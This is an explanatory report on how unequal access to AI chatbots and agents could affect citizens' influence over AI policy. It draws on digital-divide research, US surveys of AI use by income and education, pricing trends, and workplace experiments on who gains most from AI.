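# Unequal access to AI tools and its effect on democratic oversight of AI

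## The question and the chain of causes behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools, especially chatbots, can help people analyse a problem, draft a document and argue a case. People need the same skills when they try to influence a government. If those who are already skilled, educated or rich gain more from AI than others do, they may also gain more influence over public decisions, including decisions about AI itself. But AI could also narrow the gap, since a tool that drafts a competent letter for anyone may be most useful to people who could not have written one themselves.

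### Two comments on one proposed rule

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, take written comments from anyone and consider them before it decides, a procedure called notice-and-comment. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency proposes looser limits on the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. A woman who lives beside a data centre uses a free chatbot to summarise the proposal of several hundred pages, find the two questions on which the agency wants evidence, and turn her notes about smoke on her street into three orderly pages. The company that owns the data centre also uses AI. Its staff give a paid system the engine logs and cost records, ask it for the best objections to the company's position, and draft replies. Lawyers check the result, which is eighty pages long and includes substitute wording for the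 rule.

Both are cases of AI augmentation, in which a person or organisation uses AI to do a task better, faster or at larger scale than they could alone. The idea is older than the technology. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) used "augmentation" to mean increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and work out solutions.

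The quality of a comment matters because officials do not decide by counting comments. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Tips for Providing Effective Comments on EPA Actions* (2024), tells the public that commenting is not a vote and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. It advises people to suggest specific wording, supply documents the agency has not seen and answer opposing views, often within 30 days. A chatbot can help with much of that, but it cannot supply the facts. Brookings' *How to effectively comment on regulations* (2018) explains that the procedure assumes government specialists know their field but not how a policy will affect a specific market, activity or person. The resident can add to what they know because she sees what happens on her street when the generators run. Without AI, the company would still have sent a good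 comment, while she might have sent none. It is therefore an open question which of them gained more from AI, even though the company's comment is still stronger.

AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, change the comparison again. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents differ from earlier tools because users delegate a goal to them and not just a piece of the work. They expect inequality in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They add that two people with the same agent may get different results because one knows better how to direct it.

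### Older gaps: the internet and the news

That last point has a long history in research on the digital divide, which is inequality in having a technology, using it well and benefiting from it. The term dates from the mid-1990s, when the US Department of Commerce began to report on who had computers and internet connections. Van Dijk (2017) recounts in *Digital Divide: Impact of Access* that the first researchers looked almost only at this kind of physical access, now known as the first level of the divide. Access gaps tend to widen while early adopters pull ahead, then narrow once a majority is connected. Some researchers expect nearly everyone to catch up eventually, while others expect some groups to stay permanently ahead with newer and more expensive equipment.

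Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, measured people's skill at finding information online. She watched 54 randomly chosen internet users from a New Jersey county at a university office as they tried to find five things online, with no time limit. Half found all five, and the slowest of these took about twelve times as long as the fastest. While 94 percent found tax forms, only 61 percent found a site that compared presidential candidates' views on abortion. Hargittai concluded that information on candidates does little for participation if people cannot find it. Her sample was small, well-off and highly educated, and the more educated people in it did not clearly do better. Leaving out current students, people without a degree completed slightly more tasks than college graduates, though they were also younger on average. By the time of van Dijk's review, larger performance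 tests had shown education to be the strongest predictor of digital skill.

The third level concerns what people gain from being online. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch population about these gains. People of higher social status benefited more in several important domains, and more extensive internet use did not explain the difference. This fits van Dijk's observation that less educated people in some rich countries spend more time online than highly educated people, who use the internet more for work, career and study. Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to benefit, and the same caution applies to counts of chatbot users.

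Communication scholars had seen something similar in newspapers a generation earlier. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that as more information flows into a society through the mass media, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. This can happen without anyone becoming less informed. The paper's clearest illustration was a series of polls asking Americans whether they expected a human being to reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share who did rose from under 20 percent to over 80 percent among the college-educated, but reached 38 percent among people with only a grade-school education.

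They gave five reasons for expecting such gaps:

- Educated people read and understand more easily.
- They already know more, so they notice a topic and can place it.
- They know more people with whom they discuss public affairs.
- They seek out such information more, and people in general accept and remember what suits their existing views.
- Newspapers, which then carried most news of science and politics, catered to educated readers.

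A chatbot that explains a bill in plain words is clearly relevant to the first reason, but it does much less for a person who never asks about the bill because they haven't heard of it.

The 1970 evidence was more suggestive than conclusive. The moon polls did not measure what respondents had read, and by 1965 the college group contained more young people than before. A second test compared a town that had gone a week without its local paper because of a strike with a nearby town that still had its paper. On an 11-item test of current events, college-educated residents outscored high-school-educated residents by 0.44 correct answers in the first town and 1.08 in the second. But the towns differed in other ways, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike. Tichenor and colleagues also acknowledged that television, which people of all educational levels watched, might be a "knowledge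 leveler".

Half a century of later research supports the core of the idea but not that hope. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, pooled research published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the claim that more media information widens gaps between educational groups. Television seemed to leave the gaps unchanged, while print and especially online media widened them. Scholars still dispute how general the widening is, and some comparisons of countries over time find none.

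The cause of the gap matters as much as its size. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (Wirz, de León and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys with web browsing records from 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated participants read less news about the virus and knew less about its origin, though not about its severity. However, they learned more from the articles they read than better educated participants did, so the gap came from differences in who read the news. Similarly, an AI tool could help its less skilled users most and still leave less skilled people behind as a group because few of them use it.

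Donohue, Tichenor and Olien (1973) offered a reason why a gap in knowledge might become a gap in power. In *Mass Media Functions, Knowledge and Social Control*, published three years after their first paper, they argued that control of knowledge is central to gaining and keeping power. Their claim is about societies in general, and whether it holds for AI policy depends on how citizens can reach the people who make that policy.

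### What democratic oversight of AI consists of

Democratic oversight of AI is the ability of citizens, directly or through legislatures, regulators, courts and the press, both to learn what AI developers do and to change it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a standard treatment in public administration, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this account, a developer that voluntarily publishes a safety report is transparent but not yet accountable. Bovens also distinguishes consultation from accountability, because people who are consulted speak before a decision and cannot call anyone to account for it afterwards. Democratic oversight needs both, so that citizens have a say before officials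 settle the rules and can hold developers to account for what they do.

Citizens have six main channels for overseeing AI. They can vote out officials whose AI policy they dislike, though AI is only one of many issues in an election. Their representatives can pass laws that impose duties on developers, and legislative committees can summon executives to testify. Public consultation, called notice-and-comment in the United States, lets people submit evidence and objections directly to officials. Regulators write the detailed rules, carry out inspections and issue fines. Courts hear claims from people harmed by AI systems and decide whether agencies have acted within the law. Journalists can publish information that developers would prefer to keep private, though they cannot compel developers to act.

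Skill in analysis and writing matters more in some forms of democratic oversight than in others. Every vote counts equally, but the influence of a court filing or a comment on a technical rule depends largely on the work its author can put into it. AI tools should therefore make the most difference in consultation, regulation and litigation, where influence was already unequal.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from these channels. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that free elections and a free press have always been compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence, so there is little reason to think that they will restrain AI companies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful about oversight of government agencies, whose decisions are often too technical for outsiders to judge. It argues that AI could make these decisions easier to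 understand, so that courts, Congress and the public could examine their substance as well as the procedure behind them. The sceptical argument seems too strong as a general rule, since legislatures have imposed costly duties on powerful industries before. But it does reveal a risk in the hopeful one, because the industries under scrutiny can also use AI to understand these decisions more easily.

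### From access to rules

For unequal access to AI to produce unequal influence over AI, five things have to happen in order:

1. **Access and use.** Some groups have better AI tools than others, or use them more.
2. **Gain per user.** Those who use AI get better at tasks that matter in politics. A levelling effect narrows the performance gap between more and less skilled users; an amplifying effect widens it.
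3. **Political voice.** People spend the gain on telling officials what they want, whether by voting, writing a comment on a proposed rule or anything in between.
4. **Official response.** Decisions change with what a group asks for, a property that political scientists call responsiveness.
5. **Rules on AI.** The decisions that change include those that bind AI developers.

The chain can break at any step. A lawyer who saves five hours a week with AI may spend them with her children rather than on public affairs. In *Digital Divide*, Norris (2001) compared internet use in 179 nations and found early signs of a break at the third step. Among people who were already online, some used the internet to take part in public life and others did not, a gap she called the democratic divide. Each link also needs its own evidence, since an experiment in which AI improves essays does not show whether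 officials read them.

The end of the chain may also affect its beginning. In van Dijk's model of the digital divide, unequal resources cause unequal access, which causes unequal participation in society, which reinforces the unequal resources. Rules on AI could work the same way, because they can affect what the tools cost, who may use them and whether schools and libraries provide them.

### A formula for the ratio of influence

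A little arithmetic shows how the first two links combine. Take a high-skilled group H and a low-skilled group L, and let R0 be the influence of an average member of H divided by that of an average member of L before AI. A share u of each group uses AI, and each user becomes more effective by a fraction g. In a group with an initial influence of 1 per head, the non-users stay at 1 and the users rise to 1 + g, so the average becomes (1 − u) + u(1 + g), or 1 + u·g. The new ratio is therefore

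R = R0 × (1 + uH·gH) / (1 + uL·gL)

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves. They start from R0 = 2, which means the average member of H has twice the influence of the average member of L.

| Invented case | uH | gH | uL | gL | R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L's users gain twice as much, but half as many use AI | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.00 | none |
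| Equal gains per user | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.11 | up about 6% |
| Amplifying effect | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.41 | up about 20% |
| L's users gain twice as much, and use is equal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.81 | down about 10% |

The ratio rises whenever uH·gH is larger than uL·gL. In the top row, AI narrows the gap among people who use it, but the ratio between the groups stays the same because the lower rate of use in L cancels the larger gain. We therefore need figures on both rates of use and gains among users to tell how AI affects the ratio. The changes are modest compared with the initial inequality, since even the amplifying case adds only 0.41 to a ratio that began at 2.

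The formula is a simplification, and it leaves out organisations, which could matter more than what it includes. The company in the example belongs to neither H nor L. It can run as many agents as it can pay for, whereas the resident has only her evenings to check what a chatbot has written. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors could overwhelm public consultations with large numbers of agents, though they also think agents could help citizens draft proposals and run campaigns. Skilled and unskilled citizens might keep pace with each other while both fall behind firms.

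Preferences are also missing. A rise in R matters for policy only to the extent that groups H and L disagree about the rules for AI. If they want the same rules, it changes only who is heard.

The formula treats a submission that is 20 percent more effective as having 20 percent more influence on officials, whoever sends it. The EPA's remark about form letters suggests that influence is less proportional, with a thousand polished but identical messages adding almost nothing and a single new fact adding a great deal. Officials may also give more weight to people and organisations they already know.

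Finally, AI could alter R0 through the labour market, without anyone using it to write to an official. Bell and Korinek (2024) argue in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that if AI lowers the value of human work and the gains go to a few, the resulting inequality increases the influence of elites, and a weakened democracy is then less able to reduce the inequality. Even equal access to chatbots would do little to stop this cycle.

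## Who uses AI, and how good a model they can get

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and people with high incomes or university degrees use them considerably more than others. These rates of use are the two values of u in the formula above. But the formula counts all users equally, whether they ask a free chatbot one question a month or direct a dozen AI agents at work. This becomes less realistic as AI improves.

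### Use by income, education, age and sex

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults ever use a chatbot, based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The share was 41 percent among people with lower incomes and 66 percent among those with upper incomes. The difference by age was larger, with 66 percent of adults under 30 using chatbots but only 23 percent of those aged 65 or over. The income gap may partly reflect age, because many retired people have low incomes.

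Some other differences were small. Half of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots, and Republicans and Democrats used them at almost the same rate. Black and Hispanic adults (49 percent each) were about as likely to use them as white adults (46 percent), while Asian adults were much more likely to (70 percent).

The US Census Bureau found a steeper income gradient when it asked a different question. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises a June 2025 survey in which the bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. Someone had in 40.2 percent of households with incomes under $25,000, compared with 76.7 percent of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. The share also rose with education, from 29.6 percent of people who had not completed high school to 46.1 percent of those with a high-school diploma or its equivalent, and it was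 higher still among people who had been to college. Asking about the household will overstate individual use, especially in large households.

The gaps are wider for daily use and for use at work. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports on 1,163 adults surveyed in the last week of June 2025. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 67 percent used generative AI for personal purposes, against 46 percent of those whose education ended with high school. The figures were 20 and 8 percent for daily use, and 33 and 12 percent for use at work. People with some college education but no bachelor's degree used it daily as often as graduates did. Use at work also rose with income, from 9 percent of people with less than $30,000 a year to 34 percent of those with $100,000 or more.

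Estimates of how many adults use AI at work vary widely. In the Brookings survey, 21 percent of all adults used generative AI in their professional role. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 55 percent of 1,090 adults said in November 2025 that they used AI at their workplace at least occasionally. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, used the same panel for its own survey and the one Brookings commissioned, so question wording probably explains much of the difference between those two results. Comparing groups within one survey is more reliable than comparing levels across surveys.

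Those comparisons show how large a levelling effect would have to be to keep the ratio where it was. Dividing uH by uL gives the break-even point, which is how many times as much the average user in the disadvantaged group must gain from AI as the average user in the advantaged group.

| Survey | Kind of use | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot | Upper income, 66% | Lower income, 41% | 1.6 |
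| Census Bureau, June 2025 | Anyone in household, past two months | $150,000 or more, 76.7% | Under $25,000, 40.2% | 1.9 |
| NORC, Nov 2025 | Personal | Bachelor's degree, 78% | High school or less, 50% | 1.6 |
| NORC, Nov 2025 | At work | Bachelor's degree, 74% | High school or less, 38% | 1.9 |
| Brookings, June 2025 | Daily, personal | Bachelor's degree, 20% | High-school graduate, 8% | 2.5 |
| Brookings, June 2025 | At work | Bachelor's degree, 33% | High-school graduate, 12% | 2.8 |

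Less advantaged users would thus have to gain between 1.6 and 2.8 times as much as advantaged ones. The highest figures come from the middle of 2025, and use has grown since. But regular use is probably a better guide than "ever uses" to who could use AI for a public consultation, and that multiple is higher for regular use.

### Which gaps are closing

The gap between men and women has narrowed the most. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues found them about equal. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, so the two years are not perfectly comparable. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women) and to say they are extremely or very confident in using them (22 percent, compared with 15 percent).

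The best evidence on how the education gap in AI use has changed comes from NORC, which surveyed 1,245 adults in April 2025, 1,121 in August and 1,090 in November. Between April and November, personal use grew from 59 to 78 percent among people with a bachelor's degree and from 39 to 50 percent among people with a high-school education or less, so the gap widened from 20 to 28 points. The gap in use at work was 31 points in April, 20 in August and 36 in November.

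These swings call for some caution because sampling error alone could move the gap by about nine points between two waves, if a third of respondents fell into each education group. The relative gap hardly changed. Graduates were about 1.5 times as likely as the least educated group to use AI personally in April, and about 1.6 times as likely in November. The data do not establish that the education gap is growing, but they show no sign that it closed during a year of fast growth. The Brookings respondents' recollections also suggest that it did not close, since 55 percent of college graduates said they used AI more than they had a year earlier, compared with 27 percent of high-school graduates.

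Whether the age gap is narrowing, as NORC describes it, depends on which ages are compared. In personal use, the gap between people over 60 and those aged 30 to 44 shrank from 25 points to 15, but the gap between people over 60 and adults under 30 grew from 18 points to 23. In the Pew data, people in their thirties and forties have more or less caught up with the youngest adults.

The surveys of AI use by income each cover a single point in time and use different questions, so they do not show whether the gap is changing. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) analysed surveys of about 1,000 US parents and 1,800 teenagers from 2025 and 2026. Parents with higher incomes used AI more and encouraged their children to use it more, which could pass the gap on to the next generation.

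Van Dijk argues that gaps in internet access narrow only once a majority of people are connected. About half of people in the United States now use chatbots, so it is too early to tell whether the gap in use between education levels will follow the same path as the gap between men and women.

It is also unclear how many non-users want to start using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons for staying away, which did not include cost. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and fewer than a third said the same about not knowing how to use a chatbot. About seven in ten thought it unlikely that they would start within a year. But 20 percent of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of upper-income adults. For some people, lack of interest may reflect how little they know about what a chatbot could do for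 them.

Occupation explains only part of the variation in AI use at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked adoption to detailed occupations and tasks in a nationally representative survey. It found that people in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do. Two paralegals or two union officers may therefore differ as much in their use of AI as people in quite different jobs.

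### Differences between countries

Sharp and colleagues report that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than use of earlier, more technical AI tools did. They credit its interface, which works in ordinary language. They do not claim that poorer countries have caught up, and fast growth from a low starting point can still leave a large gap.

Government decisions in a developer's home country can affect access to AI as much as local incomes do. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). A newspaper in Nairobi or a consumer group in Brussels that relied on the model would have had no say in that decision and could have done little but wait or switch to another model.

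### Free versions, subscriptions and token budgets

Developers commonly offer access to AI at several levels. A free version typically limits how much a person can use the stronger models. A subscription raises the limits and adds features. Businesses can also pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The number of tokens that users can afford, or that their plan allows, limits how much the model can read, write and reason for them.

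A 300-page document like the environmental proposal in the earlier example might contain 150,000 words, or about 200,000 tokens. Summarizing it once is cheap, but an agent that goes back to the full text fifty times to check a draft against it will process ten million tokens before opening any of the supporting evidence.

Few people pay for AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI counted over 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in eighteen. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that 3 percent of US households pay for AI for personal use. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites card data from the bank PNC that put the share at about 2 percent, up roughly 155 percent in a year. Most of those households paid $20 a month, and the average subscription lasted seven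 months.

Household spending figures leave out what employers buy. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, asked 373 Americans who used AI for work who had provided it. A third used a service from their employer, 50 percent used a personal subscription or none, and 11 percent used both kinds. *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports on a survey of 2,021 adults conducted with Ipsos in March 2026. Among employed people who used AI, 38 percent of those on free versions used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 percent of those who paid for their own subscription and 76 percent of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI notes that the cause could run in either direction, because employers may encourage use by buying subscriptions, or heavy users may ask for them.

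Retired people, carers and the unemployed have no employer to buy them a subscription. Employees who have one may not be free to use it for their own civic purposes, since the employer provides it for work. Paid access through work therefore seems likely to increase the political capacity of organisations more than that of their staff, though none of these surveys asked about political use.

People with different incomes also tend to use different services. Epoch AI pooled three Ipsos surveys from March and April 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in total, and broke down each service's weekly users by household income. Half of US adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, so dividing one half's share of a service's users by the other's gives a rough relative rate of use, shown in the last column below.

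| Service | Weekly users in sample | Income of $100,000 or more | Income under $50,000 | Rate of use, upper half relative to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 79.8% | 6.4% | 4.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 63.7% | 14.6% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 60.3% | 17.2% | 1.5 |
| Grok | 221 | 56.2% | 21.6% | 1.3 |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 55.9% | 19.6% | 1.3 |
| Meta AI | 359 | 36.5% | 32.1% | 0.6 |
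| All US adults | – | 50% | 24% | 1.0 |

Claude's users are the richest by far, and Meta AI is the only service in the table that people in the lower half use more. But Epoch AI estimated that only 3.0 percent of US adults used Claude weekly at the beginning of March and 4.3 percent a month later, so it accounts for little of the overall difference between rich and poor. The pattern may also owe more to occupation than to price, since much AI use happens at work. The table does not separate free from paid use, so a rich and a poor user of ChatGPT appear in the same row even if one has a much better model.

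### How two users can have very different capability

Sharp and colleagues expect three kinds of inequality in AI agents, which they call availability, quality and quantity. These categories help to describe differences in access to AI.

An AI agent is available to people only if it is sold legally in their country, runs on infrastructure that works there, and is one they can afford, understand the language of and operate. Sharp and colleagues add that access to a model is not enough, because a working agent also needs software around the model that is still complex to set up.

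An AI agent's quality has five components: the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed, its reliability, its ability to use other software and data, and its behavioural tendencies, such as how aggressively it negotiates. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and the ability to use other software and data to matter most for inequality. An agent that cannot reach a database or file a form can only give its user advice.

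Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run at once. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, so quantity can partly make up for lower quality. However, similar agents produce overlapping work, so the benefit of adding more may fall sharply. Groups of agents with different models, tools and roles do better.

In a survey like Pew's, the woman who lives beside the data centre and an engineer at the company that owns it would both say that they use a chatbot. Hers is free and works on whatever she thinks to upload, one request at a time, until she reaches the day's limit. His employer has connected its system to years of engine logs. The company can give each question in the proposal to a separate agent, have other agents criticise the drafts, and leave them all running overnight. Fifty copies of the same agent might all raise versions of the same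 objection, so the company also benefits from staff who know how to divide up the work.

Evidence on how many people use agents in this way comes mainly from developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, over 10 percent of users at some point ran three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

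Use also grew steeply inside OpenAI. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI or have worked for it as paid contractors, and tokens measure volume, not useful work. The legal figure is relevant to oversight because a company's lawyers often draft its comments to regulators. Adoption outside OpenAI was lower and more uneven.

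Differences in capability matter most when two parties want opposite things. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, described a hypothetical restaurant owner in Texas who has only a smartphone and a free chatbot that cuts off after a while. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer to deny a claim, and her largest competitor to undercut her prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses.

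The same paper leaves open whether this is any worse than existing forms of inequality. Long before AI, a landlord could hire a better lawyer than a tenant could. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. Whether AI leaves the tenant worse off depends on how she fares with a weak agent against a strong one, compared with how she fares with no help against a human lawyer. No study cited here has measured this.

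Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely more heavily on agents, which leaves them more exposed to errors and interruptions. The company's lawyers will probably notice if its system invents a legal citation, but the resident may have nobody to check what hers produces.

### Models restricted to selected organisations

Some frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have not been for sale to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing their own software, citing a large improvement in the model's ability to hack into computer systems. Axios reports that OpenAI also began with a restricted preview of its Sol model for trusted partners and select organisations. It describes the result as a hierarchy that runs from free users through paying users, power users and preview users to a small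 class of insiders.

Anthropic had a serious reason to restrict Mythos Preview, since releasing it to everyone would have given it to criminals at the same time as hospitals and banks. Equal access to every model is therefore not obviously desirable, even for someone who cares a great deal about political equality. But the restriction lets a private company decide who gets a powerful tool first, and people outside the chosen group cannot easily judge the tool for themselves.

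The lead from restricted access can be short. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use in June 2026, about two months after the Mythos preview, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and judged the preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In July, Axios still listed the more powerful Mythos as restricted to a few trusted organisations. A lead in hacking is also weak evidence of a lead in writing comments on regulations, and the public model may have been just as good at that.

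### Falling prices and the token divide

One of two competing forecasts is that falling prices will close the gap in access to AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

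Business data also show prices falling, but more slowly. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, based on records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. At that rate, prices would fall about threefold in a year. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, found that prices were still falling sharply in October, but noted that no single index captures all activity.

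Epoch AI measures the cost of a fixed level of performance, while Ramp's data reflect what firms choose to buy. A firm that moves to a newer and more expensive model gives up part of the saving, which helps explain the gap between 13-fold and threefold. The two estimates also cover different periods and customers, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The second forecast is that the most capable AI will remain scarce. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close a gap in access to intelligence. Spending by large companies lends this some support. Stan (2026), in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled*, describes companies struggling with AI costs even as the price per token fell. If the two figures in her title cover the same firms and period, those firms responded to cheaper AI by using about 150 times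 as many tokens as before.

Both forecasts can be right, because the first concerns a fixed level of performance and the second concerns the frontier, which keeps moving. Suppose that the cost of any given level falls 13-fold a year, and that a company can spend k times as much on a task as a resident can. The time before she can afford what the company buys today is

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(13)

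The delay is about 11 months if the company can spend ten times as much, about 22 months if it can spend a hundred times as much, and about 32 months if it can spend a thousand times as much. She eventually gets each level of performance, but by then the company has a better one. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that it applies to long tasks for agents as well as to test questions, and neither is certain.

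Whether the delay matters depends on the task. She needs a certain level of help to understand a proposed rule and write a clear letter about it, and once that level is cheap, she will continue to have it. Sharp and colleagues similarly suggest that a "good-enough" tier may serve most basic purposes if the gains from better models taper off. But in a dispute with the company, her position depends on what AI the company has at the same time. The EPA often allows only 30 days for comments, so an 11-month delay lasts far longer than the comment period.

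Lower prices also don't change the ratio between budgets. After a 13-fold fall in price, a person with $20 a month and a firm with $20,000 can each buy 13 times as many tokens, but the firm can still buy a thousand times as many as the person. How much this advantage matters depends on how soon extra tokens stop helping. For a three-page letter, they stop helping almost at once. But if the public file on a rule contains thousands of pages of engineering data, the firm's AI agents can keep looking for errors in its opponents' evidence long after the person's budget has run out.

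## Who gains more from the same AI tool

At the rates of use in the surveys above, less advantaged people would have to gain between 1.6 and 2.8 times as much from AI as advantaged people to keep the ratio of influence unchanged. Since early 2023, researchers have tested who gains more, mostly by giving the same tool to people of different skill and comparing their work. More of these studies have found that AI narrowed the gap than that it widened it. But nearly all of them concern paid work, and most compare people who were already quite similar.

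### Four early studies of people at work

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Their working paper covered 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. The figures that follow come from the version later published in *Science*, which covered 453. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first, the researchers told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT and let them use it for the second. Experienced people in the same occupations then graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access.

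People with access to ChatGPT took about 16 minutes instead of 27, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. The correlation between a person's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so earlier performance predicted later performance much less well. People with low first grades gained one to two points, while those with high first grades stayed at the same level. Both groups finished about ten minutes sooner, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality but not in time. Grades stopped at 7, however, which left the best writers little room to improve.

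Most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those the evaluators gave to raw ChatGPT output. Two people who submit much the same machine-written text will get similar grades. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular firm. This seriously limits how well the result applies to comments on a proposed rule, where the most valuable part may be a fact that only the writer knows.

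In the working paper, Noy and Zhang also found that people whose writing was weak compared with their other skills gained no more from ChatGPT than anyone else. They were testing whether ChatGPT does most for people who have good ideas but write badly.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. From the autumn of 2020, the company gradually gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies that only the worker could see. The study compared the progress of 1,636 workers who had the tool with that of colleagues who did not have it yet or never got it. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised experiment. However, a check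 based on when each worker's team first received the tool found effects at least as large on the main measures of speed and output.

The AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The increase was 36 percent among the least skilled fifth of workers. The most skilled fifth saw no significant change in that number, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Less experienced workers also gained more. Those with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months who did not. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, which may be how less skilled workers picked up their habits.

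Some evidence suggests that workers also learned from the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely improved most. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). One set of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of these tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31 percent, and those in the top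 half by 11 percent.

A second assignment was a brand-strategy case in which the spreadsheet figures suggested one answer and remarks in the interview notes suggested another. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also received the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its answer. The evidence for the levelling effect comes only from the product tasks, which GPT-4 did well.

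The fourth study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), combined three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. The trials covered 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large company. The companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the data, according to MIT's Sloan business school. Developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly lie between about 6 and 46 percent. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. The published version adds that each trial was noisy and that results varied between trials, which is a reason to put limited weight on comparisons of subgroups.

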